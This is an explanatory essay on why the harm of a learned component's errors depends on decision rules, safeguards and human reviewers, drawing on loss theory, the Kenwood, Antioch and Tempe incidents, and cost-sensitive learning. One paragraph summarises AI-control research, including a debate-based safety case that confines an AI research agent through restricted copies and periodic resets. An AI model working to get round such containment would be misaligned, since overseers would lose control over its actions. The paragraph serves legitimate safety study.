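# Why the harm of a learned component's error depends on the system around it

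## What a loss function measures and what it leaves out

Many machines now contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing it out as rules. Examples include an object detector in a car and a classifier that sorts chest X-rays into "suspicious" and "clear". Engineers train and test such a part by comparing its predictions with the correct answers, or labels. The comparison measures how often, or by how much, the predictions are wrong. It doesn't measure the harm a wrong prediction does, because that harm comes from what the car or the hospital then does with the prediction.

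The component receives an input, such as a camera image, and returns a prediction, such as "pedestrian" or "clear". The downstream system, meaning all the code, machinery, people and procedures that act on this output, turns the prediction into an action, such as braking. The outcome, such as the car stopping or hitting someone, depends on the action and the actual situation. Severity is how much harm results from a particular error in a particular situation. Training data usually contain only images and their labels, so they don't record the outcome.

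### Loss, risk and generalization bounds

A loss function assigns a number to how bad a prediction is, given the correct label. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 when the prediction and label match and 1 when they differ. For numerical predictions, a common loss is the squared difference between prediction and label. For a component that reports a probability, the log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If an event occurs, the loss is about 0.1 for a forecast of 90% and about 2.3 for a forecast of 10%. An object detector's loss adds up several kinds of mistake. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists missed objects, wrong object types and position errors among them.

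A component's risk is its average loss over all the inputs it might meet, weighted by how often each one occurs. Nobody knows those frequencies, so engineers compute the average loss over a sample instead and train the component to make it small. Under the 0-1 loss, the risk is the error rate, or the probability of a mistake. Safety engineers use the word differently. In the National Academies report, safety risk depends on both how often harm occurs and how severe it is.

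A low average on the training sample may not carry over to new inputs. A generalization bound is a theorem that limits, with stated probability, the average loss on new data drawn from the same source as the training data. The computer scientist Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, a paper of 1991, gives one for the 0-1 loss. Let ℓ be the number of training examples, ν the error rate on them and p the true error rate. Let h be the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family of candidate rules is: it is the largest number of points that rules in the family can split into two groups in every possible way. Then, with probability 1 − η and for every rule in the family at once,

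p < ν + √[(h(ln(2ℓ/h) + 1) − ln η) / ℓ].

Linear rules on 99 measurements have h = 100. With η = 0.05, the square root is about 0.093 for 100,000 examples and about 0.033 for a million. A linear rule that gets 1% of a million training examples wrong therefore has a true error rate below about 4.3%, at 95% confidence.

The theorem requires that training examples and later inputs come independently from one fixed source, and the National Academies committee notes that real deployments violate such assumptions. This is a serious problem, but even if the assumptions held, the bound would limit only how often predictions differ from labels.

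### How the prediction took the action's place

Loss originally measured the consequences of a person's decision, rather than the difference between a prediction and a label. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) set out a general theory of decisions under uncertainty and defined a weight function W(F, d), the loss from making the final decision d when F is the true distribution of the data.

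Wald's example is a factory lot with an unknown proportion p of defective units, which an inspector must accept or reject after checking a sample. Accepting is better if p is below some threshold p₀, and rejecting is better if p is above it. Wald's definition of loss includes the severity of an error. The loss is c₁(p − p₀) for accepting a bad lot and c₂(p₀ − p) for rejecting a good one, where the constants may differ. If p₀ is 5% and c₁ is 1,000, the loss from accepting a lot is 10 if 6% of its units are defective and 200 if 25% are.

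Somebody has to provide those constants. Wald treated the weight function as "a datum of the problem", fixed before the statistical work begins, and conceded that it may be hard to put into numbers, especially when the decision is whether to accept or reject a scientific hypothesis. For such cases he offered "simple" weight functions, which take only the values 0 and 1. Under a simple function that counts acceptance as wrong above 5.5% defectives, accepting the 6% lot carries the same loss as accepting the 25% lot. A loss function could therefore ignore severity as early as 1950, though only as a deliberate approximation to a loss that still concerned actions. Wald also observed that one can usually interpret a decision as accepting a hypothesis. Accepting the lot, for example, means accepting that p is below p₀. Most statisticians had defined decisions that way from the outset, but Wald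 chose not to, for the sake of generality.

In Vapnik's 1991 setting, a generator produces inputs, a "supervisor" attaches the correct response to each, and a learning machine is trained to match the supervisor's responses. There is no separate decision. The loss L(y, f(x, w)) measures the discrepancy between the supervisor's response y and the machine's response f(x, w), where w selects one rule from the machine's family of rules.

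Haussler and Barron (1992), in *How Well do Bayes Methods Work for On-Line Prediction of {±1} values?*, make the link between the two definitions explicit. Their paper is a little later than Vapnik's, so it is not evidence of how the change came about historically. They start from decision theory, with a loss on pairs of outcome and action. Then, in a single line, they make the set of actions for classification identical to the set of labels, so the action becomes a prediction of the outcome. The only possible action in the model is then to name a label. They also state the condition that actions affect neither the present outcome nor later inputs and outcomes. They write that the model suits predicting the weather much better than learning to fly an airplane.

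For many purposes, using the loss in place of the actual harm does little damage. Vapnik reports that new training principles cut a neural network's error on handwritten digits from a US Postal database from 5.1% to 3.3%, compared with about 2.5% for people. The error rate is a sound measure of how well the network reads digits but a rougher measure of misdirected mail, because a wrong first digit in a ZIP code points to another region of the country, while a wrong last digit usually points somewhere nearby. Each misreading counts as one error, and the image of a single digit does not show its place in the code.

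Learning theory allows a loss to depend on more than labels and predictions. *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) states the general problem for a loss Q(z, α), where z is whatever the data contain and α selects the rule. Pairs of input and label are a special case of z. The loss leaves out harm when people define it only on labels and predictions, or when they collect data that contain nothing else.

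### The harm of a prediction

A formula for harm has to put the missing steps back. Write ŷ for the prediction and y for the correct label. Let c be the context, meaning the facts outside the prediction and label that affect the harm, such as speed, available safeguards and who is told. Let π be the rule by which the downstream system turns a prediction and a context into an action. Let s be the true state of the world, which includes y and whatever else decides how the action turns out (some facts, such as speed, can belong to both c and s). If H gives the harm of an action in a state, the harm of the prediction is

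H(π(ŷ, c), s).

Suppose a pedestrian stands 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the detector returns "clear". If the braking rule π relies only on the detector, the car hits the pedestrian. If π also makes the car brake whenever a radar reports an obstacle, the car stops in time. If the conditions c then change so that mud covers the radar, the car hits the pedestrian even under this second rule. The prediction is "clear" and the label is "pedestrian" in all three cases, so a loss computed only from the prediction and the label is the same.

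A loss that depends only on the prediction and label cannot express that difference, because it assigns a single value to each pair. If the harm is 0 in one case and 100 in another, any single number for the pair ("clear", "pedestrian") is wrong by at least 50 in one of them. At best, such a loss can record the average harm of that kind of error over the situations in which it occurs. That average can be useful, but it goes out of date when engineers alter π or the mix of contexts shifts. It is also specific to one detector, because a new model may make exactly as many misses as the old one but make them at higher speeds.

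In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), Kush Varshney reached a similar conclusion from the engineering definition of safety. The usual loss function compares a predicted label with the true one and returns an abstract measure of prediction error, which is not expressed in lives lost or quality of life lost. Varshney argued that the loss may also need to depend on the input to capture harm to people. This helps only to the extent that the input reveals the context. A camera image may show a wet road, but it will not show whether the backup brake works or what the rule π is.

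Varshney also asked whose harm H measures. In lending, the applicant wants approval regardless of their record, the lender wants to approve only applicants who are likely to repay, and society wants protected groups to be treated fairly. The usual loss function matches only the lender's preference.

This objection does not apply to a loss that takes c, s and π as inputs. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) studies systems that predict the costs in an optimization problem and then act on the solution. Its loss is the excess cost of the resulting decision over the best one, calculated with the true costs. In the smallest example, the decision is a number between −½ and ½, and its cost is that number times a price the system must predict. If the true price is 1, the best decision is −½. A prediction of 3 leads to that decision, so its loss is 0, although its squared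 error is 4. A prediction of −0.1 has a smaller squared error, 1.21, but it leads to the decision ½, which has an excess cost of 1.

This loss jumps as the prediction crosses zero, and standard proofs of generalization bounds do not cover it. *Generalization Bounds in the Predict-then-Optimize Framework* (El Balghiti, 2019) provides bounds that do. When the feasible decisions form a polyhedron, the bounds grow at most logarithmically with its number of corners. A theorem can therefore limit the average cost of decisions, not just of predictions, provided that someone has written the downstream rule as an optimization problem and the data record the true costs.

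Cyber-physical systems, such as surgical robots, self-driving cars and smart power grids, join computation to physical machinery. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) judged that the learned parts of these systems have so many possible outcomes that it is nearly impossible to list them, let alone assign a loss to each.

### From error rate to expected harm

Without such a loss, an engineer may know only the error rate and want to infer something about harm. Count only harm that errors cause, so that a correct prediction contributes zero. Then the expected harm per input is

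(error rate) × (mean harm per error).

A test on labelled data estimates the first factor. The second depends on H, π and c. If the error rate is at most ε and no error can do more harm than Hmax, the expected harm is at most ε·Hmax. No tighter bound follows from those two numbers, because every error might do the maximum harm.

Take two systems that each process 10,000 inputs with a 1% error rate.

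| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 100 |
| Harm of the errors | 1 unit each | 99 cost nothing, one costs 10,000 |
| Total harm | 100 | 10,000 |
| Mean harm per error | 1 | 100 |
| Mean harm per input | 0.01 | 1 |
| ε·Hmax | 0.01 | 100 |

Systems A and B have the same error rate, but A's errors cause 100 times as much harm. The bound is exact for A and 100 times too high for B. If an engineer removes 99 of the 100 errors, the error rate falls to 0.01% in either system. This removes 99% of the harm in A but may remove none in B, because the one remaining error may cause all of B's harm.

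Testing B for harm directly is also harder than testing it for errors. If the harmful error occurs on average once in 10,000 inputs, a fresh test of 10,000 inputs has about a 37% chance of containing no such case, and the engineer would then measure a mean harm of zero. Vapnik gives bounds for losses that stay below a fixed ceiling and notes that, for losses without a ceiling, no such bound is possible without further information about how often large values occur. The margin of 0.033 computed above was for a loss between 0 and 1. For a loss between 0 and 10,000, the same additive bound gives a margin of about 330 units per input, in a system whose true mean is 1. Sharper inequalities narrow the margin, but it still grows with the ceiling. Putting harm into the loss therefore doesn't fully solve the problem when the harm is rare and very large.

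The National Academies report compares a 5% error rate, considered excellent on the image-classification test ImageNet, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that safety standards expect from critical subsystems. The committee considers the gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone. But the first figure is a rate of wrong labels and the second is a rate of subsystem failures, so they are directly comparable only where each wrong label causes a failure. The committee proposes designing systems that make their decisions under substantial perceptual uncertainty, which amounts to changing π.

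The same product of frequency and severity appears in research on controlling advanced AI. Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so only average behaviour over long periods counts. The formal target is to come within a multiple of ρk√T of the value that a well-behaved system would achieve over T decisions, where ρ is the largest difference a single decision can make and k is the delay before retraining can take new data into account. This guarantee is meaningful only if ρk is small compared with the total value at stake. *Online learning 3: Adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes*, a post on the Alignment Forum, similarly notes that the guarantees of standard online learning models often weaken in proportion to the gap between the best and worst achievable results.

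*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) builds the separation into an argument for safety. The hypothetical system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, after training in which two models debate and a human judges. Part of the argument is meant to show that training keeps the agent's error rate in use below ε. A further claim, defended separately, is that the system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes at that error rate. This depends on the deployment keeping Hmax tolerable, so Buhl and colleagues describe ways to limit what an error can do: one copy of the model answers questions and cannot run code, while another works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, before a reset. They did not think anyone could yet make a strong case on this pattern, since several steps need further research.

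There are four views on who should supply H, π and c. Some researchers think whoever trains the component should write error costs into the training loss, for instance as a cost matrix, which lists a cost for each combination of predicted and true class. Others want the component to report an accurate probability and leave its user, who knows the costs, to set the decision threshold, the probability above which the system acts as if the positive class were true. A third group, in robotics and automated driving, would score perception errors by how much they change the plan, that is, the actions the planner chooses from the perceived scene. Safety engineers tend to start from the whole system and its hazards, which are states that can lead to harm under some conditions of the surroundings, and derive from these what each component must achieve.

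## How the rest of the system changes the harm an error does

All four views need an account of what makes one error worse than another. That depends on at least five things besides the prediction and the label.

- The physical situation limits what any action can achieve. A car at 50 km/h needs more than twice as much road to stop as a car at 30 km/h.
- The rule that turns outputs into actions determines whether an error changes anything. One car may brake as soon as its detector reports an obstacle, while another waits a second for confirmation.
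- An error can last for one camera image or for several seconds. If a detector misses a pedestrian once and finds her in the next image, the car loses only a fraction of a second.
- Safeguards, such as a separate emergency brake, can prevent the harm after the error has happened.
- The people who receive an output may check it, overlook it or pass it on to someone else.

In the formula H(π(ŷ, c), s), the rule π includes safeguards and people to the extent that they respond to the output in a regular way. The context c includes facts such as whether the driver is watching the road. The formula can account for duration only if ŷ stands for a series of predictions instead of one.

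### One late detection at two speeds

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian standing in a car's path until she is 15 metres away. The car takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². A car with speed v, reaction time t and braking a needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a).

At 30 km/h (8.3 m/s), the car travels 4.2 metres before the brakes act and 5.0 metres while braking, so it stops after about 9 metres, almost 6 metres short of her. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), it needs 6.9 + 13.8 = 20.7 metres to stop. Only 8.1 metres remain when braking begins, so it hits her at √(13.9² − 2 × 7 × 8.1), which is about 9 m/s or 32 km/h. Below about 41 km/h, the car stops before reaching her and the late detection does her no harm.

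The other quantities in the formula matter as much as speed does.

| Speed | First detected at | Delay before braking | Braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 15 m | 0.5 s | 7 m/s² | Stops |
| 50 km/h | 15 m | 0.5 s | 7 m/s² | Hits at 32 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 15 m | 0.5 s | 9 m/s² | Hits at 25 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 15 m | 1.5 s | 7 m/s² | Hits at 50 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 22 m | 0.5 s | 7 m/s² | Stops |

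The last row shows the effect of duration. If the camera takes ten images a second, detecting her at 22 metres instead of 15 means missing her in five fewer images, which is enough to avoid the collision at 50 km/h. At 30 km/h the detector could miss her in six more images and the car would still stop. Scoring the detector by the number of missed images would therefore make the harmless case look worse.

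### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

People carry out most of π in a school security system, unlike in a car, where software does. Baltimore County, Maryland, runs Omnilert's gun-detection software on its schools' security cameras. The software flags objects that resemble firearms, and Omnilert's staff look at the images and forward those that still seem to show a gun. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*, the district's safety staff should then review each alert and either validate it and notify the police, or cancel it, which ends the matter. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only for their awareness.

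On 20 October 2025, the software flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was outside Kenwood High School with friends and a bag of crisps after football practice. The alert went out at 7:04 pm. By 7:06, two district safety officials and a police liaison had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Allen told The Baltimore Banner, a local news outlet, that police pointed guns at him, handcuffed him, searched him and found the crisp bag.

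Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings that November. The alert had gone to fifteen people, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, watched the video and paused to enlarge the image. The investigators found that zooming in on the student's hand on a phone could cause a user to overlook the text saying the alert had been cancelled. The principal noticed that text only after police had cleared the school grounds. Contrary to the popular account, the Inspector General found that the software had responded to the position, angle and movement of Allen's hand rather than to the crisp bag alone. According to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the Inspector General also reported that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police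 become involved.

A classification score would include the false positive at 7:04 but nothing that happened afterwards. If the principal had seen the cancellation, the same false positive would have taken a few people two minutes to deal with. Nearly all false positives end this way. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports the Inspector General's finding that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. These figures imply that fewer than 4 in 10,000 of the software's flags needed a police response. The system was usable only because people stopped almost all the other flags, so the harm of a typical false positive depended on how well they did so.

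Four students, including Allen, sued Omnilert, the county, its Board of Education and individual school and police officials on 17 November 2026. Their complaint alleges more than the Inspector General found, and no court has yet ruled on it. *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, summarizes the allegation that the principal sent the officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether the alert was still active. Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, describes the police stop as the complaint presents it, with at least six patrol cars, eight officers, several with guns drawn, and all four boys on their knees in handcuffs. Matthews reports two further allegations about the software, that it gave a 90% probability of a firearm and that more than 99% of alerts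 in the county's schools were false positives. The second goes beyond the Inspector General's finding, because some alerts that needed no police call involved replica weapons and so weren't necessarily detection errors.

The Inspector General found no racial bias in the software, which doesn't take a person's race into account. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, disputes this. The Banner reported that he also asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the boys had been white. Examining the detector can't answer that question, because it concerns the people who handle alerts.

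Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same product but sends its alerts only to the security team, which reviews them before involving the police. Its director of school safety, Jason Stoddard, told The Baltimore Banner that "principals are not security experts" and that limiting who sees alerts can prevent miscommunication. He also said the district had had no false positives, but he evidently doesn't count toy weapons, since he described contacting the parents of flagged children who had been playing with them. Charles County is much smaller than Baltimore County, and its record doesn't prove that its procedure is safer. But because its principals don't receive alerts, they can't pass on one that has been cancelled. The Inspector General's recommendations were also procedural: reviewing how many people receive alerts, having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training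 them twice a year.

### A missed gun in Nashville

Nine months before the Kenwood incident, a student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed a 16-year-old girl, wounded at least one other student and then killed himself. The school also used Omnilert's software, but a district spokesperson said it had failed to detect the pistol, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025).

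The system's failure to activate probably wasn't a misclassification, though it sounds like a false negative. The spokesperson told CNN that the shooter's position relative to the cameras had kept the system from activating, and Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said that the gun had not been visible, as Musa reported in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*. Omnilert later told WPLN News, a Nashville broadcaster, that the district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, including one in the cafeteria that pointed at a different part of the room. The software later raised an alert from that camera when police officers drew their guns.

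Omnilert has an interest in this account because a wounded student is suing it, alleging that it failed to disclose adequately how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility. But the district also attributed the failure to the shooter's position. If the company and the district are right, the classifier never received an image of the gun. It may have classified every image it did receive correctly, and a test on those images would then find no error, even though the security system as a whole missed a gun in a crowded cafeteria.

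The case also shows why the harm that follows an error can differ from the harm the error causes. The harm caused by a wrong prediction is the difference it makes compared with a correct one:

H(π(ŷ, c), s) − H(π(y, c), s).

At Kenwood, a correct prediction would have prevented all of the harm, because there would have been no alert and no police. At Antioch, the harm of the missed detection depends on what an alert could have achieved. Fraser told Musa that in most cases the system starts an emergency response within 20 seconds of detecting a weapon. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union argued that attackers usually keep a gun hidden until shortly before they use it, which leaves almost no time to intervene. Omnilert says its current understanding is that this gun stayed concealed until the shooting. If so, an alert might have brought help to the wounded sooner without preventing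 the first shots. We therefore can't tell from the deaths alone how much harm the missed detection did.

### The crash in Tempe

Unlike Kenwood, which involved one wrong output and several people, a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 involved a long series of wrong outputs and several parts of the system that could have made them harmless. A Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the final seconds from the car's data. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its sensors first detected her.

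| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
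| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |

The sensors detected her more than five seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross. It predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded those positions. After each change, it treated her as a new object with no known movement and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When it kept the same class for long enough, it assumed that she would travel along the lane as a vehicle or cyclist would.

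The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to treat a situation as an emergency if avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, the software held back its braking for one second, without alerting the operator in the driver's seat, while it checked the hazard and gave her a chance to take over. After that second, the car would brake if it could still prevent the crash within those limits. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften a collision. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

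A rough calculation shows how much this rule mattered. Based on the speeds the NTSB recorded, the car was about 22 metres from her when the software recognized the emergency. Police tests found that it could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, enough to stop from its speed at that moment in roughly 21 metres. With the same prediction at the same moment, immediate full braking could therefore have avoided the collision or reduced it to a slow one. Immediate braking within Uber's limits would still have led to an impact at about 56 km/h, because the braking had to build up so slowly.

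Uber told the investigators that it introduced the delay because it worried about false alarms, which could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. The delay reduced the harm of false alarms but increased the harm of another kind of error. The harm of a false alarm also depends on the situation, since hard braking is more dangerous with another car close behind. Other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars in 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, although the NTSB doesn't say that false alarms caused any of these.

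The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the car's brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. In these simulations, emergency braking began 1.4 seconds before the time of the actual impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognized the emergency. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, an independent British organization, staged the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

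The remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin a response that prevented the collision. Five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each test car, and supervisors rarely checked the videos of the operators who remained.

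The investigators named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but they treated her distraction as a typical effect of automation. They cited research showing that people are worse at noticing an automated system's failures when it seldom fails. The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Expected harm is the error rate multiplied by the mean harm per error, but these two factors may not be independent. If fewer errors make a supervisor less watchful, each remaining error may do more harm, so halving the error rate may not halve the expected harm.

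A classification score would have counted the wrong classes without showing that the class kept changing. If someone had labelled the woman as a pedestrian in a recording of the crash, every class the software assigned her would have counted as wrong. A detector that called her a bicycle throughout would have received the same score, but the software would then have kept the record of her movement. The score also leaves out the discarded history, the one-second delay, the disabled emergency braking and the operator's phone.

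### Whether a better detector would have been enough

A better detector would have prevented the harm at Kenwood, because without an alert the principal would have had nothing to pass on. It very likely would have prevented the harm in Tempe as well. Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross and braked in time. That version also kept an object's history when its class changed and treated crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of better classification. At Antioch, however, if the company and the district are right about the camera's view, even a perfect classifier would have missed the gun, and the remedy was to point more cameras at more of the room.

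Even where the objection holds, the severity of an error still depends on more than the detector. The Kenwood false positive would have done almost no harm if the principal had noticed a text message, and the same misclassifications in Tempe might not have led to a death if Volvo's emergency brake had been on. The NTSB similarly concluded that the risk posed by the limitations of Uber's system depended on the safeguards around it. Its investigators considered identifying objects a hard task for any automated driving system and expected developers to plan for failures. Safety engineers use hazard analysis to try to find such dangerous combinations in advance.

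A better detector can reduce errors in every system that uses it, while a change to the alert procedure in Baltimore County helps only that county. Safeguards also have drawbacks. Human reviewers get distracted, and a second braking system can interfere with the first. But a safeguard can work against errors that nobody predicted, because an emergency brake or a lower speed helps whether the software mistakes a pedestrian for a bicycle or for a vehicle.

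Uber changed both the detector and the system around it before it resumed testing in December 2018. It removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard even when that would only soften a crash, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second employee back in each car. It also limited testing to 25 mph (about 40 km/h). At that speed, a car with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 7 m/s² stops in about 14.5 metres, so it would stop for the pedestrian first detected at 15 metres.

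## The view that error costs belong in the training loss

If a missed gun does more harm than a false alarm, the most direct remedy is to build that difference into the loss, which researchers call cost-sensitive learning. This brings back something like Wald's two constants, one for accepting a bad lot and one for rejecting a good one. Using the 0-1 loss is also a choice about costs, because it sets them equal, and few people would choose equal costs if asked. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives the example of a cancer test, where a missed tumour may lead to the patient's death and a false alarm is much less serious.

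Penalizing all errors equally is especially harmful when the dangerous case is rare. If 1% of scans show a tumour, a classifier that labels every scan healthy is 99% accurate, and ordinary training is likely to produce a similar classifier. If the loss penalizes misses heavily, that classifier scores badly and training favours one that finds tumours. Generalization bounds still apply because the loss has a fixed maximum.

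### The cost matrix and the decision threshold

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) set out the standard theory, which starts from a cost matrix. For a gun detector, this matrix has four entries.

| | No gun present | Gun present |
|---|---|---|
| Predict "no gun" | c₀₀ (correct) | c₀₁ (miss) |
| Predict "gun" | c₁₀ (false alarm) | c₁₁ (correct) |

Elkan treats a prediction as an action: to predict "gun" is to act as if a gun were present. Let p be the probability of a gun given the image. The expected cost of raising an alert is

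(1 − p)c₁₀ + p·c₁₁,

and the expected cost of staying silent is

(1 − p)c₀₀ + p·c₀₁.

An alert is the better choice when the first sum is no greater than the second. Collecting the terms gives

(1 − p)(c₁₀ − c₀₀) ≤ p(c₀₁ − c₁₁).

Elkan assumes that an error always costs more than a correct prediction in the same situation, so both brackets containing costs are positive. If correct predictions cost nothing, c₁₀ is simply the cost of a false alarm, c_FP, and c₀₁ the cost of a miss, c_FN. Solving for p then gives the decision threshold:

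p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 0.1. Only the ratio matters, so harm can be measured in dollars or injuries, as long as both errors use the same unit.

A cost table can lead to the right decisions and still misstate the harm. Elkan's example is the cost matrix supplied with a well-known German credit dataset. It gives a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for the other two outcomes. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant was, so both kinds of refusal should have the same cost. The table counts a lost profit of 1 as a cost when the bank refuses a good customer, but doesn't count the same profit as a gain when the bank accepts one. The bank is actually 8 units better off with four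 customers who borrow and repay than with one customer for each of the four outcomes, but the table shows a difference of 6. The mistake doesn't change the lending threshold, which depends only on the difference in cost between lending and refusing for each kind of applicant. It would matter to someone using the table to judge whether a safeguard is worth its price.

### A guard or armed police

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missed gun does 1,000 units of harm. A false alarm does 1 unit if a guard looks at the camera and 100 if the school sends armed police. The detector gives one image a 1% probability of showing a gun.

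| Response to an alert | Threshold | Expected cost of an alert at 1% | Expected cost of silence at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guard checks the camera | 1/1,001, about 0.001 | 0.99 | 10 |
| The school sends armed police | 100/1,100, about 0.09 | 99 | 10 |

The detector should raise an alert in the first case but not in the second. The threshold differs by a factor of about 90, even though the classifier, the image and the label are the same.

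The wrong threshold can be worse than no alert. Among 1,000 images that each have a 1% probability of showing a gun, about ten show one. Ignoring all the images causes 10,000 units of harm, while sending a guard each time causes 990. If the school starts sending police but keeps the threshold it used for guards, the false alarms cause 99,000.

Most real procedures mix the two responses. If a guard reviews every alert and one false alarm in 100 still leads to a police response, the average false alarm costs about 2 and the threshold is about 0.002. An engineer can put that average into the cost table, but it stays correct only while guards keep stopping the other 99.

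### How costs enter training

Engineers can apply the costs before, during or after training.

Before training, they can resample the data. Elkan proved a formula for the right proportion. For a classifier with a threshold of 0.5, they keep every positive example and multiply the number of negative examples by c_FP/c_FN. The school would keep one gun-free image in 1,000 if guards respond and one in ten if police do. Duplicating the gun images instead avoids discarding data, but the model may then learn the peculiarities of a few pictures.

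During training, they can reweight the examples, multiplying the loss on each gun image by c_FN and on each other image by c_FP. With the log loss, the best output for an image whose true probability is p becomes

q = c_FN·p / (c_FN·p + c_FP(1 − p)),

which is at least 0.5 exactly when p reaches the threshold derived above. For the image with a 1% probability, q is about 0.91 with the guards' costs and 0.09 with the police costs. The decisions are right, but the output no longer means "the probability of a gun", and anyone who reads 0.91 that way will be badly misled.

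After training, they can leave the model alone and move the threshold.

If the model's probabilities are accurate, all three methods lead to the same decisions. The best reason to put costs into training is that many models can't represent the true probabilities. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010), in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved that moving the threshold is optimal, given enough data, if the family of rules available to the model includes the true one. If it doesn't, the best rule in the family changes with the cost ratio. Their example has two overlapping groups of points, one stretched horizontally and the other vertically, and a classifier that can only separate them with a straight line. The best line when misses are very harmful is at right angles to the best line when false alarms are very harmful. Moving the threshold shifts the line but can't turn it. Training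 with costs in the loss can turn it, so that a model too simple to avoid errors makes them where they do less harm.

Dmochowski and colleagues also tested this on 1,000 loan applicants of a German bank, using the actual profit or loss on each loan as the cost. Moving the threshold earned an average of 3.0 Deutschmarks per applicant, and weighting the training examples earned 19.8. The standard errors were 18.1 and 14.7, so the averages alone are weak evidence that weighting is better. A sign test, which counts how often one method does better and ignores by how much, favoured weighting. On two small data sets with 81 and 178 positive examples, cost-sensitive training brought no substantial benefit. When the class with the more harmful errors is rare, the number of examples of that class limits what a model can learn, however many examples of the other class there are.

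Other results support leaving training unchanged. Elkan, whose paper gave cost-sensitive learning its foundations, concluded that rebalancing the data has little effect on standard Bayesian classifiers and decision trees, and recommended training them on the data as given and applying the costs to the resulting probabilities. Maloof, in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, found that resampling, moving the threshold and changing the cost matrix all gave classifiers on the same ROC curve, which plots the share of positives caught against the rate of false alarms. The methods changed the trade-off between the two without improving the curve.

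In neural networks, the effect of weighting errors by cost can disappear. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained standard networks with weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a significant effect early on, but after enough training most of the networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. A likely reason is that once a network fits every training example, it has no training errors left for the weights to prioritize. L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored part of the effect, but the size of the effect then depended partly on the regularization strength. The case for including costs in training is therefore weaker for large networks, such as modern object detectors, than for simple models.

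### Costs that differ from case to case

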